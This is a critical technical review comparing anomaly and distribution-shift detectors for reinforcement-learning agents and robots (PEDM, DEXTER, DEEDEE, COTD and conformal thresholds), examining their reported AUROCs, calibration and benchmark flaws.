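| RIQN | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.67 | 0.25 / 0.42 | 0.40 / 0.46 |
| PEDM | 0.55 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.93 | 0.58 / 0.85 | 0.47 / 0.90 |

The +12% on Reacher probably means that the reward fell. Reacher's rewards are negative, so a fall from −44 to about −49 is a change of +12% relative to −44. Haider and colleagues name only CartPole as a task where the reward did not visibly decline.

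### Where PEDM's advantage comes from

For severe disturbances, PEDM is the best detector on three tasks and ties with KNN+ on HalfCheetah. On Pusher, it leads KNN+ by only 4 points. KNN+ needs no neural network, so the learned physics model contributes little on HalfCheetah and Pusher. Haider and colleagues also call KNN+ a very strong baseline.

PEDM has its largest lead on CartPole, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.65, although the severe disturbances there reduce the policy's reward by only 2%. The policy corrects each push before the pole tips far, so the states stay familiar and the baselines detect nothing unusual. PEDM detects that the actions no longer have their usual effect. This is useful for early warning of a worn motor. But if harmless changes should raise no alarm, detecting these disturbances is close to a mistake, and the baselines with AUROCs near 0.5 come closer to the desired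 behavior.

PEDM does not use reward in its score, and it misses a 1% change because the resulting errors are small. On Reacher, Haider and colleagues also varied the strength of the external force continuously. Every detector improved as the force grew and the reward fell, and PEDM already did well when the reward had fallen only slightly. In tests like this one, larger errors come with more harm to the policy, but this need not be true in general. Doubling the weight of a finger that the robot rarely uses might cause large errors and no harm. A slight loss of grip might cause only small errors but could still make the robot drop a fragile object.

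Haider and colleagues attribute PEDM's advantage mainly to its use of the action, but LSTM+ also receives the action and reaches only 0.64 on CartPole and 0.57 on Reacher. PEDM differs from LSTM+ in other ways, including its five networks, predicted variances and minimum over samples. Haider and colleagues compared single networks with ensembles and deterministic networks with probabilistic ones, and the probabilistic ensemble performed best, but the published comparison covers only one disturbance on HalfCheetah. An ensemble of LSTM+ networks with the same minimum rule would have been a useful control.

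RIQN's weak results may reflect a lack of training data. Danesh and Fern trained it on 10,000 trajectories, while the version in this comparison presumably had the same 45 episodes as the other predictors. On Pusher and Reacher, with 150 steps per episode, that is fewer than 7,000 transitions, which may be too few for a recurrent network without access to the actions.

Many AUROCs for the minor disturbances were far below 0.5. Haider and colleagues attribute these low values to the quick movement at the start of CartPole and Pusher episodes, a rare phase in which density scores are high. The disturbance usually begins later, so most of these high scores fall on steps labelled normal.

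To estimate the size of the effect, suppose that a fraction $f$ of the normal steps belong to the opening phase and score higher than everything else, and that the disturbance has no effect on the scores. The AUROC is then $0.5(1-f)$. If the opening lasts 15 steps and the disturbance starts at step 30, $f$ is one half and the AUROC is 0.25. If scores instead rise during a normal episode, the AUROC is above 0.5 even when the disturbance has no effect on them. To avoid this problem, some later benchmarks compare scores at the same time step.

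Later studies used PEDM as a baseline. When Nasvytis and colleagues reran it on CartPole and Reacher, it again detected most strong disturbances, but its AUROC for altered body mass on Reacher was only about 0.6. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* ranks PEDM as the strongest of its baselines that use the action.

### PEDM's thresholds

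An operator also has to choose a threshold. Haider and colleagues tried three, all taken from the five clean validation episodes, and report PEDM's F1 scores with them on severe disturbances. They give no F1 scores for the baselines, so the methods can be compared only by AUROC.

| Threshold | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean validation score | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
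| Largest validation score | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 times the largest | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

About half of the test transitions are anomalous, so a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.667. PEDM scores below this on HalfCheetah when the threshold is the largest validation score, and on CartPole when the threshold is the mean validation score. Its AUROC is 0.93 on HalfCheetah and 0.96 on CartPole, so its scores separate normal from anomalous steps well, and the low F1 is largely due to the choice of threshold.

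On HalfCheetah the mean appears to be the better choice, but it could produce many false alarms. If the detector caught every anomalous step, an F1 of 0.83 would mean that it also flagged about 41% of the normal ones, or about 400 steps in a clean episode of 1,000.

Haider and colleagues attribute the poor result of using the largest validation score as the threshold on HalfCheetah to the length of its episodes. Five episodes of 1,000 steps contain more extreme values than five of 150 or 200, so the threshold is higher and the detector misses more. This is true when counting individual steps, but the threshold is equally strict on all four tasks if false alarms are counted per episode. A sixth clean episode has a one-in-six chance of containing a higher score than the first five, whether the episodes last 150 steps or 1,000. That false alarm rate is hardly conservative. More validation episodes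 would lower it, but they would also raise the threshold and cause more misses.

### The criticism of earlier benchmarks

Haider and colleagues justify their new test scenarios by the limits of earlier work. Several of their descriptions don't match the papers they cite.

They say that UBOOD, the value-uncertainty detector from Sedlmeier and colleagues, uses the entropy of the agent's predicted actions, but that is PEOC's score. They describe UBOOD's test tasks essentially correctly.

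Haider and colleagues also left UBOOD out of their comparison, on the grounds that it only works with discrete actions. Sedlmeier and colleagues built it for agents that choose among a few actions, but its score requires only an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. TD3 learns to estimate $Q(s,a)$ for continuous actions, so an ensemble of these estimates could have been used to build a version of UBOOD. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro had already used value uncertainty with continuous actions on the pendulum. Haider and colleagues overlook this experiment too, writing that the benchmark covers only Pong and CartPole. The scores on the pendulum were low, so including UBOOD might not have changed the ranking.

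The most important claim is that Danesh and Fern's anomalies consist only of noise added to the observations. The version of their benchmark described above also changes the dynamics, and they identify those cases as harder. The mistake may come from a difference between versions of the paper. Haider and colleagues copied average AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.95 for RIQN from the original publication, while the version with altered dynamics gives 0.85 to 0.89 at the shortest horizon.

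These errors weaken Haider and colleagues' claim that no earlier algorithm aimed to detect semantic changes in RL. *GalilAI* also had that aim in 2021, and they do not cite it. Their complaint that earlier tests used simple tasks is better founded. CartPole and a pendulum are much easier to model than a robot with 23 state coordinates, and PEDM's tests included several kinds of disturbance on each task.

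### Sensor faults and slow drift

Haider and colleagues also ran PEDM on the sensor faults from Danesh and Fern's benchmark. PEDM's AUROC, averaged over the faults, was higher than RIQN's published AUROC on three tasks and lower on four. They could not reproduce the published RIQN results, so the scores come from different policies and possibly from faults of different strength. On CartPole, for example, the average reward under the faults was 364 in their runs and 431 in the original.

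PEDM had AUROCs of at least 0.87 for Gaussian noise, sensor shutdown and calibration failure on every task. Sensor drift was much harder.

| Task | Reward, normal | Reward with sensor drift | PEDM's AUROC for drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −81 | −80 | 1.00 |
| CartPole | 500 | 468 | 0.57 |
| LunarLander | 222 | 193 | 0.74 |
| Ant | 3,293 | 3,173 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,824 | 2,807 | 0.65 |
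| Hopper | 2,658 | 2,599 | 0.77 |
| Walker2D | 2,238 | 2,217 | 0.63 |

Drift reduces the reward less than the other faults do, as Haider and colleagues point out, so they treat it as a minor disturbance that PEDM may miss. The results on individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. On LunarLander, drift reduced the reward by 13%, almost as much as the severe disturbances did on HalfCheetah, but PEDM's AUROC was only 0.74. On Acrobot, drift didn't reduce the reward at all, and PEDM detected it perfectly.

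A more likely reason for the misses is that PEDM predicts only one step ahead. Each prediction starts from the latest reading, which already contains almost all of the drift, so the error reflects only the small change since the previous step. Summing the errors over time, as CUSUM does, could help if each one is slightly larger than normal, but PEDM evaluates each transition separately.

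## Time-correlated disturbances and detectors built on simple statistics

PEDM's trouble with slow sensor drift is part of a wider weakness in detecting disturbances that are correlated over time. Dust on a robot's camera lens, for example, affects every later reading in a similar way, and each error may be small. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks neglected such disturbances. Most added fresh random noise at every step or changed a constant such as gravity, and the detectors judged each step separately. Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, instead computes statistics over a short window of observations. A later detector, DEEDEE, uses only two statistics.

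### Noise that looks ordinary at every step

Autoregressive noise carries over part of its earlier value. In the one-step version,

$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(Y) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)}{1-\phi^2},$$

where $\phi$ sets how much carries over and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise. Raising $\phi$ without making the noise larger overall requires a smaller $\varepsilon_t$. With $\phi = 0.95$ and a total variance of 1, the fresh noise has a variance of only 0.0975. After an error of 1.0, the next error is 0.95 on average, give or take 0.31. The two-step version replaces $Y_{t-1}$ with $Y_{t-2}$, so each error resembles the one before last.

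| Noise | Variance of fresh noise | Variance of one reading | Variance of the change between successive readings | Variance of the mean of 10 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| One-step, $\phi = 0.5$ | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| One-step, $\phi = 0.95$ | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Two-step, $\phi = 0.95$ | 0.10 | 1 | 2 | 0.46 |

If a sensor returns only this noise, a transition model trained on the uncorrelated version can only learn to predict a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its errors then have the same distribution in every row of the table, so a score based on single errors performs at chance. The distribution of the mean of ten readings does differ between rows, because errors cancel less when they persist from one reading to the next.

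A one-step model can sometimes detect one-step correlation because it predicts each reading from the previous one, and the correlation makes the change between them much smaller. Two-step correlation is harder to detect because successive errors remain independent, so a single pair of readings contains no trace of it.

### How DEXTER computes its score

DEXTER needs neither a transition model nor the agent's actions.

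1. Cut the training episodes into windows of 10 states.
2. For each window and each coordinate of the state, compute a large set of time-series features with the software library tsfresh. They include the median, the number of peaks, autocorrelations and summaries of the frequency spectrum.
3. Fit one isolation forest per coordinate to these features.
4. In deployment, compute the same features for the latest 10 states, score each coordinate with its own forest, and average the scores.

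An isolation forest is a collection of random trees. Each tree takes a sample of the training data, picks a feature at random and splits the data at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, then splits each part again in the same way. A point counts as anomalous if it takes few splits to isolate. With the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the first split has a 16 in 19 chance of falling between 4 and 20 and isolating the 20, while isolating the 3 always takes at least two splits.

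The trees can't measure how far a new value lies beyond the training range, so a value of 200 follows the same branches as the value of 20 and gets the same score. Averaging over coordinates also weakens the signal from a local fault. If one of 20 coordinates scores 0.2 higher than usual, the average rises by 0.01.

The sequential variant, DEXTER+C, follows Danesh and Fern in using CUSUM, which it applies to the amount by which each DEXTER score exceeds the clean average. The threshold comes from the highest running totals in clean episodes, with a target of false alarms in 1% of those episodes.

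In the published algorithm, the deployed rule resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, but calibration lets it stay negative. Suppose that clean scores are 0.01 below average for 100 steps and 0.01 above average for the next 100. In calibration, the total falls to −1 and climbs back to 0, so its highest value is 0. In deployment, it stays at 0 for the first 100 steps and then rises to 1, so every clean episode sets off an alarm. If clean scores vary randomly without such a trend, the false-alarm rate only about doubles. Code that follows the printed version could therefore have a false-alarm rate slightly or far above its 1% target.

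### Results on correlated noise

Nasvytis and colleagues built three kinds of test. In ARTS, the observation is a single stream of noise. ARNO adds noise to the agent's observations (a sensory anomaly), and ARNS adds noise to the state before each transition (a semantic anomaly).

The agents in ARNO and ARNS had already trained with uncorrelated noise. Light noise reduced the reward by about 1%, medium noise by 25% and strong noise by 50%. In each test episode, the noise became correlated at a random step and stayed correlated until the end. The comparison included PEDM and two changepoint detectors from statistics, OCD and a method by Chan, which mainly test for a shift in the mean. The table averages the published AUROCs over noise levels and, except for ARNO on Reacher, over the two types of correlation.

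| Test | PEDM | OCD | Chan | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| ARNO, CartPole | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| ARNO, Acrobot | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| ARNO, Reacher, one-step | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| ARNO, Reacher, two-step | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| ARNS, CartPole | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| ARNS, Reacher | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 individual settings. The Reacher results fit the calculation above, since PEDM detected one-step correlation about as well as DEXTER but was at chance for two-step correlation. DEXTER also performed poorly on Reacher when the correlation was two-step or the noise affected the state.

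DEXTER+C usually raised an alarm much sooner than PEDM+C, which applies the same accumulation to PEDM's scores. In ARNO on CartPole, it took 13 to 23 steps, compared with 79 to 199 for PEDM+C. In ARNS on Reacher, however, DEXTER+C took 194 to 199 steps for one-step correlation, close to the limit of about 200 that indicates no alarm.

The paper states that the noise keeps its magnitude when it becomes correlated, but its formulas don't show the reduction in $\varepsilon_t$ that this would require. If $\varepsilon_t had stayed the same, the total variance at $\phi = 0.95$ would have risen about tenfold, and an ordinary outlier detector would have been enough to detect the change. PEDM's AUROC of 0.51 on ARTS suggests that the variance didn't rise this much, since by a rough calculation a tenfold increase would have given a well-fitted PEDM an AUROC of about 0.77.

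All these AUROCs are harder to interpret because Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. A detector that systematically scores anomalies lower than normal steps therefore still gets a high value, but an operator without examples of the fault wouldn't know whether to treat high or low scores as the warning.

### DEEDEE's two features

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, put the number of DEXTER's features at 794 per window and coordinate. They replace these with two and keep the isolation forests, the averaging and the window of $w = 10$ steps. For the readings $x_1, \dots, x_w$ of one coordinate, the features are

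$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=1}^{w} x_i, \qquad k = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2\right).$$

The second feature is a radial basis function (RBF) similarity between the latest reading and the nine before it. It is highest when all the readings are equal and falls towards zero as they move apart. The method computes both features from the current window, and the training data affect detection only through the isolation forests. The abstract instead describes the features as a mean over the episode and a similarity to a summary of the training data.

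The scale $s$ doesn't affect the result, because an isolation forest picks its splits relative to the range of each feature. The width $\sigma$ does affect it, and Aljaafari and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ on 100 further episodes without saying whether these contained anomalies. If they did, DEEDEE's tuning used information that isn't available to a detector trained only on clean data.

Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise without computing any autocorrelation. It probably does so largely because both of its features depend on autocorrelation indirectly. For noise with a variance of 1, the sum inside the exponential averages 18 when the readings are independent. It falls to about 11 with two-step correlation at $\phi = 0.95$ and to about 4 with one-step correlation. With $\sigma^2 = 18$ and $s = 1$, these sums give similarities of 0.37, 0.54 and 0.80. The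 window mean also lies more than 1 away from zero in 28% of windows with one-step correlation, compared with about 0.2% of windows with independent noise.

The tests used ARNO and ARNS on CartPole and Reacher, and Haider and colleagues' altered dynamics on Reacher and Pusher. The table shows average AUROCs for the correlated noise. The last two columns show single-feature versions of DEEDEE.

| Test | DEXTER | DEEDEE | Mean only | Similarity only |
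|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARNO | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ARNS | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The reported average gain of about 5 points in accuracy is the difference in AUROC between DEEDEE and DEXTER on ARNO. Most of that gain comes from the three settings, out of 12, with two-step correlation on Reacher, where DEEDEE led by 16 to 18 points. The average gain over the other nine is about 1 point. DEEDEE beat DEXTER in six settings, tied in one and lost in five. With strong one-step noise on Reacher, DEEDEE scored 0.82, below DEXTER's 0.97 and PEDM's 0.87, which contradicts the text's claim that DEEDEE beat PEDM in every setting. On ARNS, the gain over DEXTER was larger, about 9 points, and again came mostly from Reacher.

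The roughly 600-fold saving in compute is in training time. For 45 episodes of Pusher, DEEDEE trained in about 2.2 seconds, PEDM in 4 minutes and DEXTER in 20 minutes. These rounded figures make DEEDEE about 550 times faster than DEXTER and 110 times faster than PEDM. For a detector that runs on a robot, the time to score a new observation matters more, and DEXTER is slow at this too. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* measured between 4 and 117 milliseconds per transition for DEXTER's features, depending on the task, and DEEDEE's two simple formulas should take far less time.

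### Detecting a 1% change as well as a large one

On changed dynamics, DEEDEE did slightly worse than DEXTER, and both did clearly worse than PEDM on severe disturbances, except on Pusher. Each cell gives the average AUROC for minor disturbances, then for severe ones. DEXTER's values on Reacher come from the 2024 paper because the comparison in *DEEDEE* lists two of Pusher's values instead.

| Task | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
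|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.65 / 0.96 | 0.75 / 0.62 | – |
| Reacher | 0.64 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.68 |
| Pusher | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.82 |

Nasvytis and colleagues conclude from their part of these results that DEXTER suits minor disturbances, PEDM suits severe ones, and a combination might work best. They attribute DEXTER's weakness on severe disturbances to its need for a window of data. That need would explain a delay, but it's hard to see why a detector that responds to a 1% change in body mass should respond less to a much larger one. On CartPole, DEXTER+C raised an alarm after 48 steps on average for the weak external force and never for the strong one.

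A simpler explanation is that these scores partly reflect the time within the episode, a problem that already affected PEDM's original tests. Late steps are more often anomalous than early ones, so if AUROC pools the steps of all episodes, a score that counts steps reaches $5/6$, or about 0.83, without using any observation. A score that counts down reaches 0.17, which the reporting convention turns into 0.83. DEXTER and DEEDEE score between 0.83 and 0.88 on Pusher in nine of ten settings each, and their scores barely differ between a 1% change and a severe one. In Haider and colleagues' tests, an ordinary isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.23 for minor disturbances on CartPole, which the convention would turn into 0.77, close to DEXTER's 0.75.

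This explanation is uncertain. When *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* checked DEXTER on clean episodes with an invented onset, DEXTER's scores didn't separate the steps before the onset from those after it. That check covered six tasks, but not CartPole, Reacher or Pusher. Repeating it on these three would show how much of the 0.85 remains on clean episodes.

### Whether two statistics are enough

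Aljaafari and colleagues take DEEDEE's results as a sign that many kinds of anomaly affect a few simple statistics in similar ways. They argue that a fault usually changes either the level of a signal or its short-term shape, which the mean and the similarity capture. For example, a worn joint that settles a few degrees off target would shift the mean. The 2026 retest on six tasks provides some support, as a detector using plain window statistics reached an AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.905 for DEXTER.

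The injected anomalies may instead be too easy to detect. At $\phi = 0.95$, the correlation is close to its maximum and the variance of the window mean rises more than eightfold, so many reasonable statistics should respond. The similarity alone matched DEXTER on ARNO, which suggests that a richer description of the signal doesn't improve detection on this test. DEXTER may also be easy to beat. Suppose that 20 of its 794 features respond to a fault and that a tree makes eight random splits on the way to a point. Only about 18% of such paths would use any of the 20. DEEDEE could then win because the isolation forest makes fewer splits on irrelevant features, even if the discarded features contain useful information.

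The results for changed dynamics already count against the broad claim. PEDM reached at least 0.95 on four of the five severe disturbances on Reacher, while DEEDEE stayed between 0.65 and 0.72. DEEDEE did better only on altered body mass, scoring 0.72 against PEDM's 0.56. These disturbances evidently leave information in the transitions that the two statistics do not capture.

DEEDEE's design prevents it from detecting some faults. It computes the same mean and the same similarity when a 0 follows −1, −1, 1, 1 (a step) as when it follows −1, 1, −1, 1 (an oscillation). DEEDEE and DEXTER also treat each coordinate separately, so neither can detect a fault that changes only the relation between coordinates.

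An experiment to decide between the two interpretations would need both real and constructed faults. The real ones could come from a robot with a worn joint, a dirty lens or a loose sensor mount, chosen without looking at any detector's scores. A constructed fault could replace one joint's readings with its readings from another clean episode, aligned by time step. Each coordinate would still behave normally on its own, so DEEDEE and DEXTER should perform at chance. The readings would no longer match the motor commands or the other joints, so PEDM should detect the fault if its transition model is reasonably accurate. The correlation break in the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues is similar, but it shuffles a coordinate's values over time, which makes a smooth signal jumpy and would probably show up in DEEDEE's similarity.

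All detectors would need the same false-alarm rate on clean runs, and each faulty run should be compared with clean runs at the same time step. If PEDM catches the constructed faults but hardly any real faults that DEEDEE misses, two statistics are enough for that robot. If DEEDEE misses many real faults that PEDM or DEXTER catches, its earlier success reflects the benchmarks more than the detector.

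Aljaafari and colleagues ask whether DEEDEE can tell kinds of noise apart or mainly detects that noise has appeared. An easier test of this, in simulation, would vary the correlation and variance of the noise independently. Lowering $\phi$ from 0.95 towards zero at a fixed variance would show how weak a correlation DEEDEE can detect. Raising the variance of uncorrelated noise would show whether DEEDEE gives the same alarm for a different fault.

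## Detectors with statistical guarantees and tests on physical robots

Haider and colleagues tried three thresholds for PEDM, and none of them worked well on all four tasks. Conformal calibration replaces such trial and error with a rule that puts a proven upper limit on the false-alarm rate. The rule works with any score, but the limit applies only to data like those used to set the threshold. The rule also does not guarantee how many faults the detector will catch.

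### A threshold from ranked clean scores

Suppose an operator sorts the scores of 99 clean cases from lowest to highest and uses the 95th as the threshold. If a new case is also clean and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, or less if scores can tie.

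For $n$ clean scores and a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

The argument requires only that the clean scores, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The scores can follow any distribution, and the model does not have to be accurate.

The "+1" matters in small samples. With 20 clean scores, the ordinary 95th percentile is the 19th-lowest score, and a new clean score exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. With the "+1", the threshold is the highest score, and the probability falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a method for detecting robot failures, uses the uncorrected percentile, so it treats its error rate as approximate.

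The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 99 independent scores, the false-alarm rate for a given set is typically within about 2 percentage points of 5%. With 19 scores, about one set in seven gives a rate above 10%.

Limiting false alarms to 5% does not ensure that a detector catches faults. A random score can meet this limit while flagging only 5% of faults. The limit can also fail when normal operation changes. If a joint wears slightly without affecting the task, scores may gradually rise until harmless runs regularly exceed the old threshold.

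### Transition estimation with an autoencoder

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, apply conformal calibration to RL agents. They want to detect two situations: the agent reaches a state it rarely met in training, or the environment's transition function has changed. To cover both, they call a transition OOD if

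$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}[s' \mid s, \pi(s)] \neq s'_{\text{obs}}\big) > \delta ,$$

where the expectation is the average next state according to the training data, $s'_{\text{obs}}$ is the next state that occurs in deployment and $\delta$ is a chosen tolerance.

Taken literally, this condition covers almost every transition in a continuous environment, because the next state almost never equals the average exactly. Prashant and colleagues presumably mean that the two are far apart, but even then some normal transitions would count as OOD. For example, if a grip on a block holds half the time, so that the block ends at height 0 or 1, the average is 0.5 and both familiar outcomes are far from it. This is partly intentional, since they also want to flag states in which the outcome is highly random.

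Their detector, COTD, estimates the transition distribution with a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). An encoder compresses the next state $s'$ into a short random code $z$, given the current state $s$. A decoder then tries to recover $s'$ from $z$ and $s$. The standard loss is

$$\|s' - \hat s'\|^2 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid s', s)\,\|\,p(z \mid s)\big),$$

where $\hat s'$ is the reconstruction, $q$ is the encoder's distribution over codes and $p$ is a reference distribution that doesn't depend on $s'$. The second term limits how much information about $s'$ the code can carry. The network therefore has to rely on what usually follows $s$, and it should reconstruct an unusual successor badly.

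PEDM predicts the next state before it occurs, whereas the CVAE receives the next state as an input. If a block slides 1.2 instead of 1.0, a network whose code can hold a lot of information could copy the 1.2 and show almost no error. A code that can hold very little information makes the CVAE behave more like an ordinary predictor. Like Danesh and Fern's recurrent network, the CVAE doesn't receive the action.

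### What the guarantee covers

To calibrate the detector, Prashant and colleagues run the agent for $M$ steps in the training environment and collect the reconstruction errors of all $N$ networks in an ensemble. They sort these $M \times N$ errors and take the one at position $\delta MN$ as the threshold. The detector flags a transition if all $N$ networks have errors above this threshold. They claim this guarantees a true-positive rate of $1-\delta$.

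The calibration alone can't guarantee that, because it uses only clean steps. With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the 5th percentile of clean errors, so a typical network's error exceeds it on 95% of clean steps. The errors of five networks all exceed it on 75% to 95% of clean steps, depending on how strongly they are correlated. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use the ensemble to reduce false positives.

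For a single network, the claim would hold if errors during faults were generally at least as large as in normal operation, because at least 95% of faulty steps would then exceed the threshold too. But raising an alarm on 95% of steps at random would achieve the same rate. Requiring all five networks to agree could also lower the guaranteed rate to 75%. The method can instead support a limit on false alarms. With $\delta = 0.95$, it should flag at most about 5% of clean steps, if the steps are exchangeable.

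### COTD against PEDM, DEXTER and value uncertainty

The experiments tested agents trained with the RL algorithm Advantage Actor-Critic on four simulated tasks. On each task, COTD ran for 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 with random changes to physical parameters such as gravity or mass, and 500 with random perturbations of the agent's actions. The table gives the AUROC for changed parameters, then for perturbed actions.

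| Detector | LunarLander | Ant | Pendulum | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COTD, five CVAEs | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.76 |
| PEDM | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.73 |
| DEXTER | 0.58 / 0.73 | 0.51 / 0.83 | 0.58 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.78 |
| DropConnect | 0.55 / – | 0.64 / – | 0.63 / – | 0.75 / – |
| UBOOD | 0.58 / – | 0.38 / – | 0.61 / – | 0.67 / – |

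COTD has the highest AUROC in three of the eight columns of results, and its lead is large only on LunarLander. DEXTER is better than COTD at detecting perturbed actions on the other three tasks. The paper reports that COTD beats other methods by at least 17% on LunarLander, 4% on Pendulum and 8% on CartPole. These figures match COTD's relative gain over PEDM, averaged over both kinds of change, but DEXTER's results were closer to COTD's than PEDM's were on LunarLander and CartPole.

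The random parameters also included values close to normal. LunarLander's gravity, for example, was −10 in training and between −0.1 and −12 in the test. Some episodes labelled as altered therefore had nearly normal conditions, which lowers every detector's AUROC.

A separate test in the unaltered environment measured how well detectors distinguish familiar states from rare ones, such as those with very high speeds. COTD's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.94, and UBOOD's between 0.76 and 0.88. The paper's "overall" score averages this test with the one on changed environments for COTD but leaves out the rare states for PEDM and DEXTER, so it doesn't compare the detectors on the same task.

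### One score per run

COTD's false-alarm limit also depends on the steps being exchangeable, which consecutive steps of one trajectory usually aren't. At 50 steps per second, 99 consecutive scores cover about two seconds. If a robot stands still during that time, all 99 scores may be low, and the scores for normal walking could then exceed the threshold at almost every step. Using data from many episodes reduces the problem, but a thousand steps from five episodes may provide little more information than five independent scores.

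A common remedy is to reduce each run to a single score, usually its maximum. With 99 clean runs and a threshold at the 95th smallest of their maxima, at most 5% of new clean runs contain any alarm. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* that only whole runs then have to be exchangeable, so the steps within them can be correlated. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also calibrates its thresholds on run maxima.

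The disadvantage is that a long recording counts as only one data point. A 5% limit requires at least 19 successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses exactly 19 and sets the threshold at the largest of their maxima. New runs must also be about as long as the old ones, because a longer run has more chances to produce a high maximum. Ward and colleagues add that hardware wear, sensor drift or a change in the operator's behaviour can invalidate the limit after deployment.

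### Who controls the robot

Physical robots make these conditions harder to meet because every run takes someone's time. Several groups, including Ward and colleagues, have still tested detectors on them. Farid, Veer and colleagues used a robot arm and a drone in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used two arms that fold towels and clean up spills in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, and Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) used a humanoid in *RAPT*.

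| Study | Source of the robot's behaviour | Hardware test runs | Simple baselines on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues, arm | imitation, then evolutionary search | 10 per setting | none |
| Farid and colleagues, drone | supervised learning in simulation | 10 per setting | none |
| Xu and colleagues | imitation of human demonstrations | 20 or 50 per setting | density estimates, clustering |
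| Ward and colleagues | remote human operator | 7 clean, 9 failed | density estimate, autoencoders, clustering |
| Munn and colleagues | RL in simulation | 15 clean, 63 anomalous | isolation forest, autoencoder and others |

Of the robots in the table, only the humanoid ran a policy trained by ordinary RL. The detectors in the other studies could also be used with an RL agent, but their accuracy might differ, since an RL policy may correct for disturbances that make an imitation policy fail.

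### Detecting a loss of performance

Farid and colleagues count an environment as OOD only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in training, and they don't look for unusual observations. The cost of a trial lies between 0 and 1, for example 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one.

Their training method produces a policy together with an upper bound $\bar C$ on its expected cost in training environments. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a policy can do on new environments from the same source than on those it trained on. After $n$ trials in the new setting with average cost $C'$ above the bound, the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this bad if the setting is no harder than training, satisfies

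$$p \le \exp\big(-2n\,(C' - \bar C)^2\big).$$

For grasping, $\bar C$ was 0.1, with 99% confidence. If the robot drops five of ten mugs, the formula gives 4.1%, which is low enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level. If it drops four, the formula gives 16.5%, which is too high. The formula is conservative because it must hold for any cost between 0 and 1. When each trial is simply a success or a failure, the binomial distribution gives an exact 1.3% chance of four or more failures in ten if the true failure rate is 10%.

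The robot arm was trained on 500 simulated mugs placed within a 10 cm range of positions. On hardware, it tried ten mugs at each of five ranges, and the detector raised an alarm only at the widest, 50 cm. In simulation, the detector had already raised an alarm at 40 cm. When bowls replaced the mugs, the detector needed only three attempts to raise an alarm.

The drone flew between obstacles, and its cost rose as it got closer to them. Ten flights with fewer obstacles caused no alarm. Ten with narrower gaps were inconclusive, with the detector's confidence at about 81% rather than the required 95%. A fan at full strength, producing wind of up to about 5 m/s, set off an alarm. The policy received only depth images, which don't show wind, so a detector that used only the policy's outputs would have had no direct evidence of it.

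Farid and colleagues ran two such detectors in simulation. One uses the highest probability that the policy assigns to any action, much like policy entropy, and the other uses the corresponding raw network output. With four obstacles instead of the usual nine, the policy performed almost the same as in training. The two baselines still flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the performance test flagged 0.1%. Whether those alarms were mistakes depends on whether the operator wants to detect novelty or only failure.

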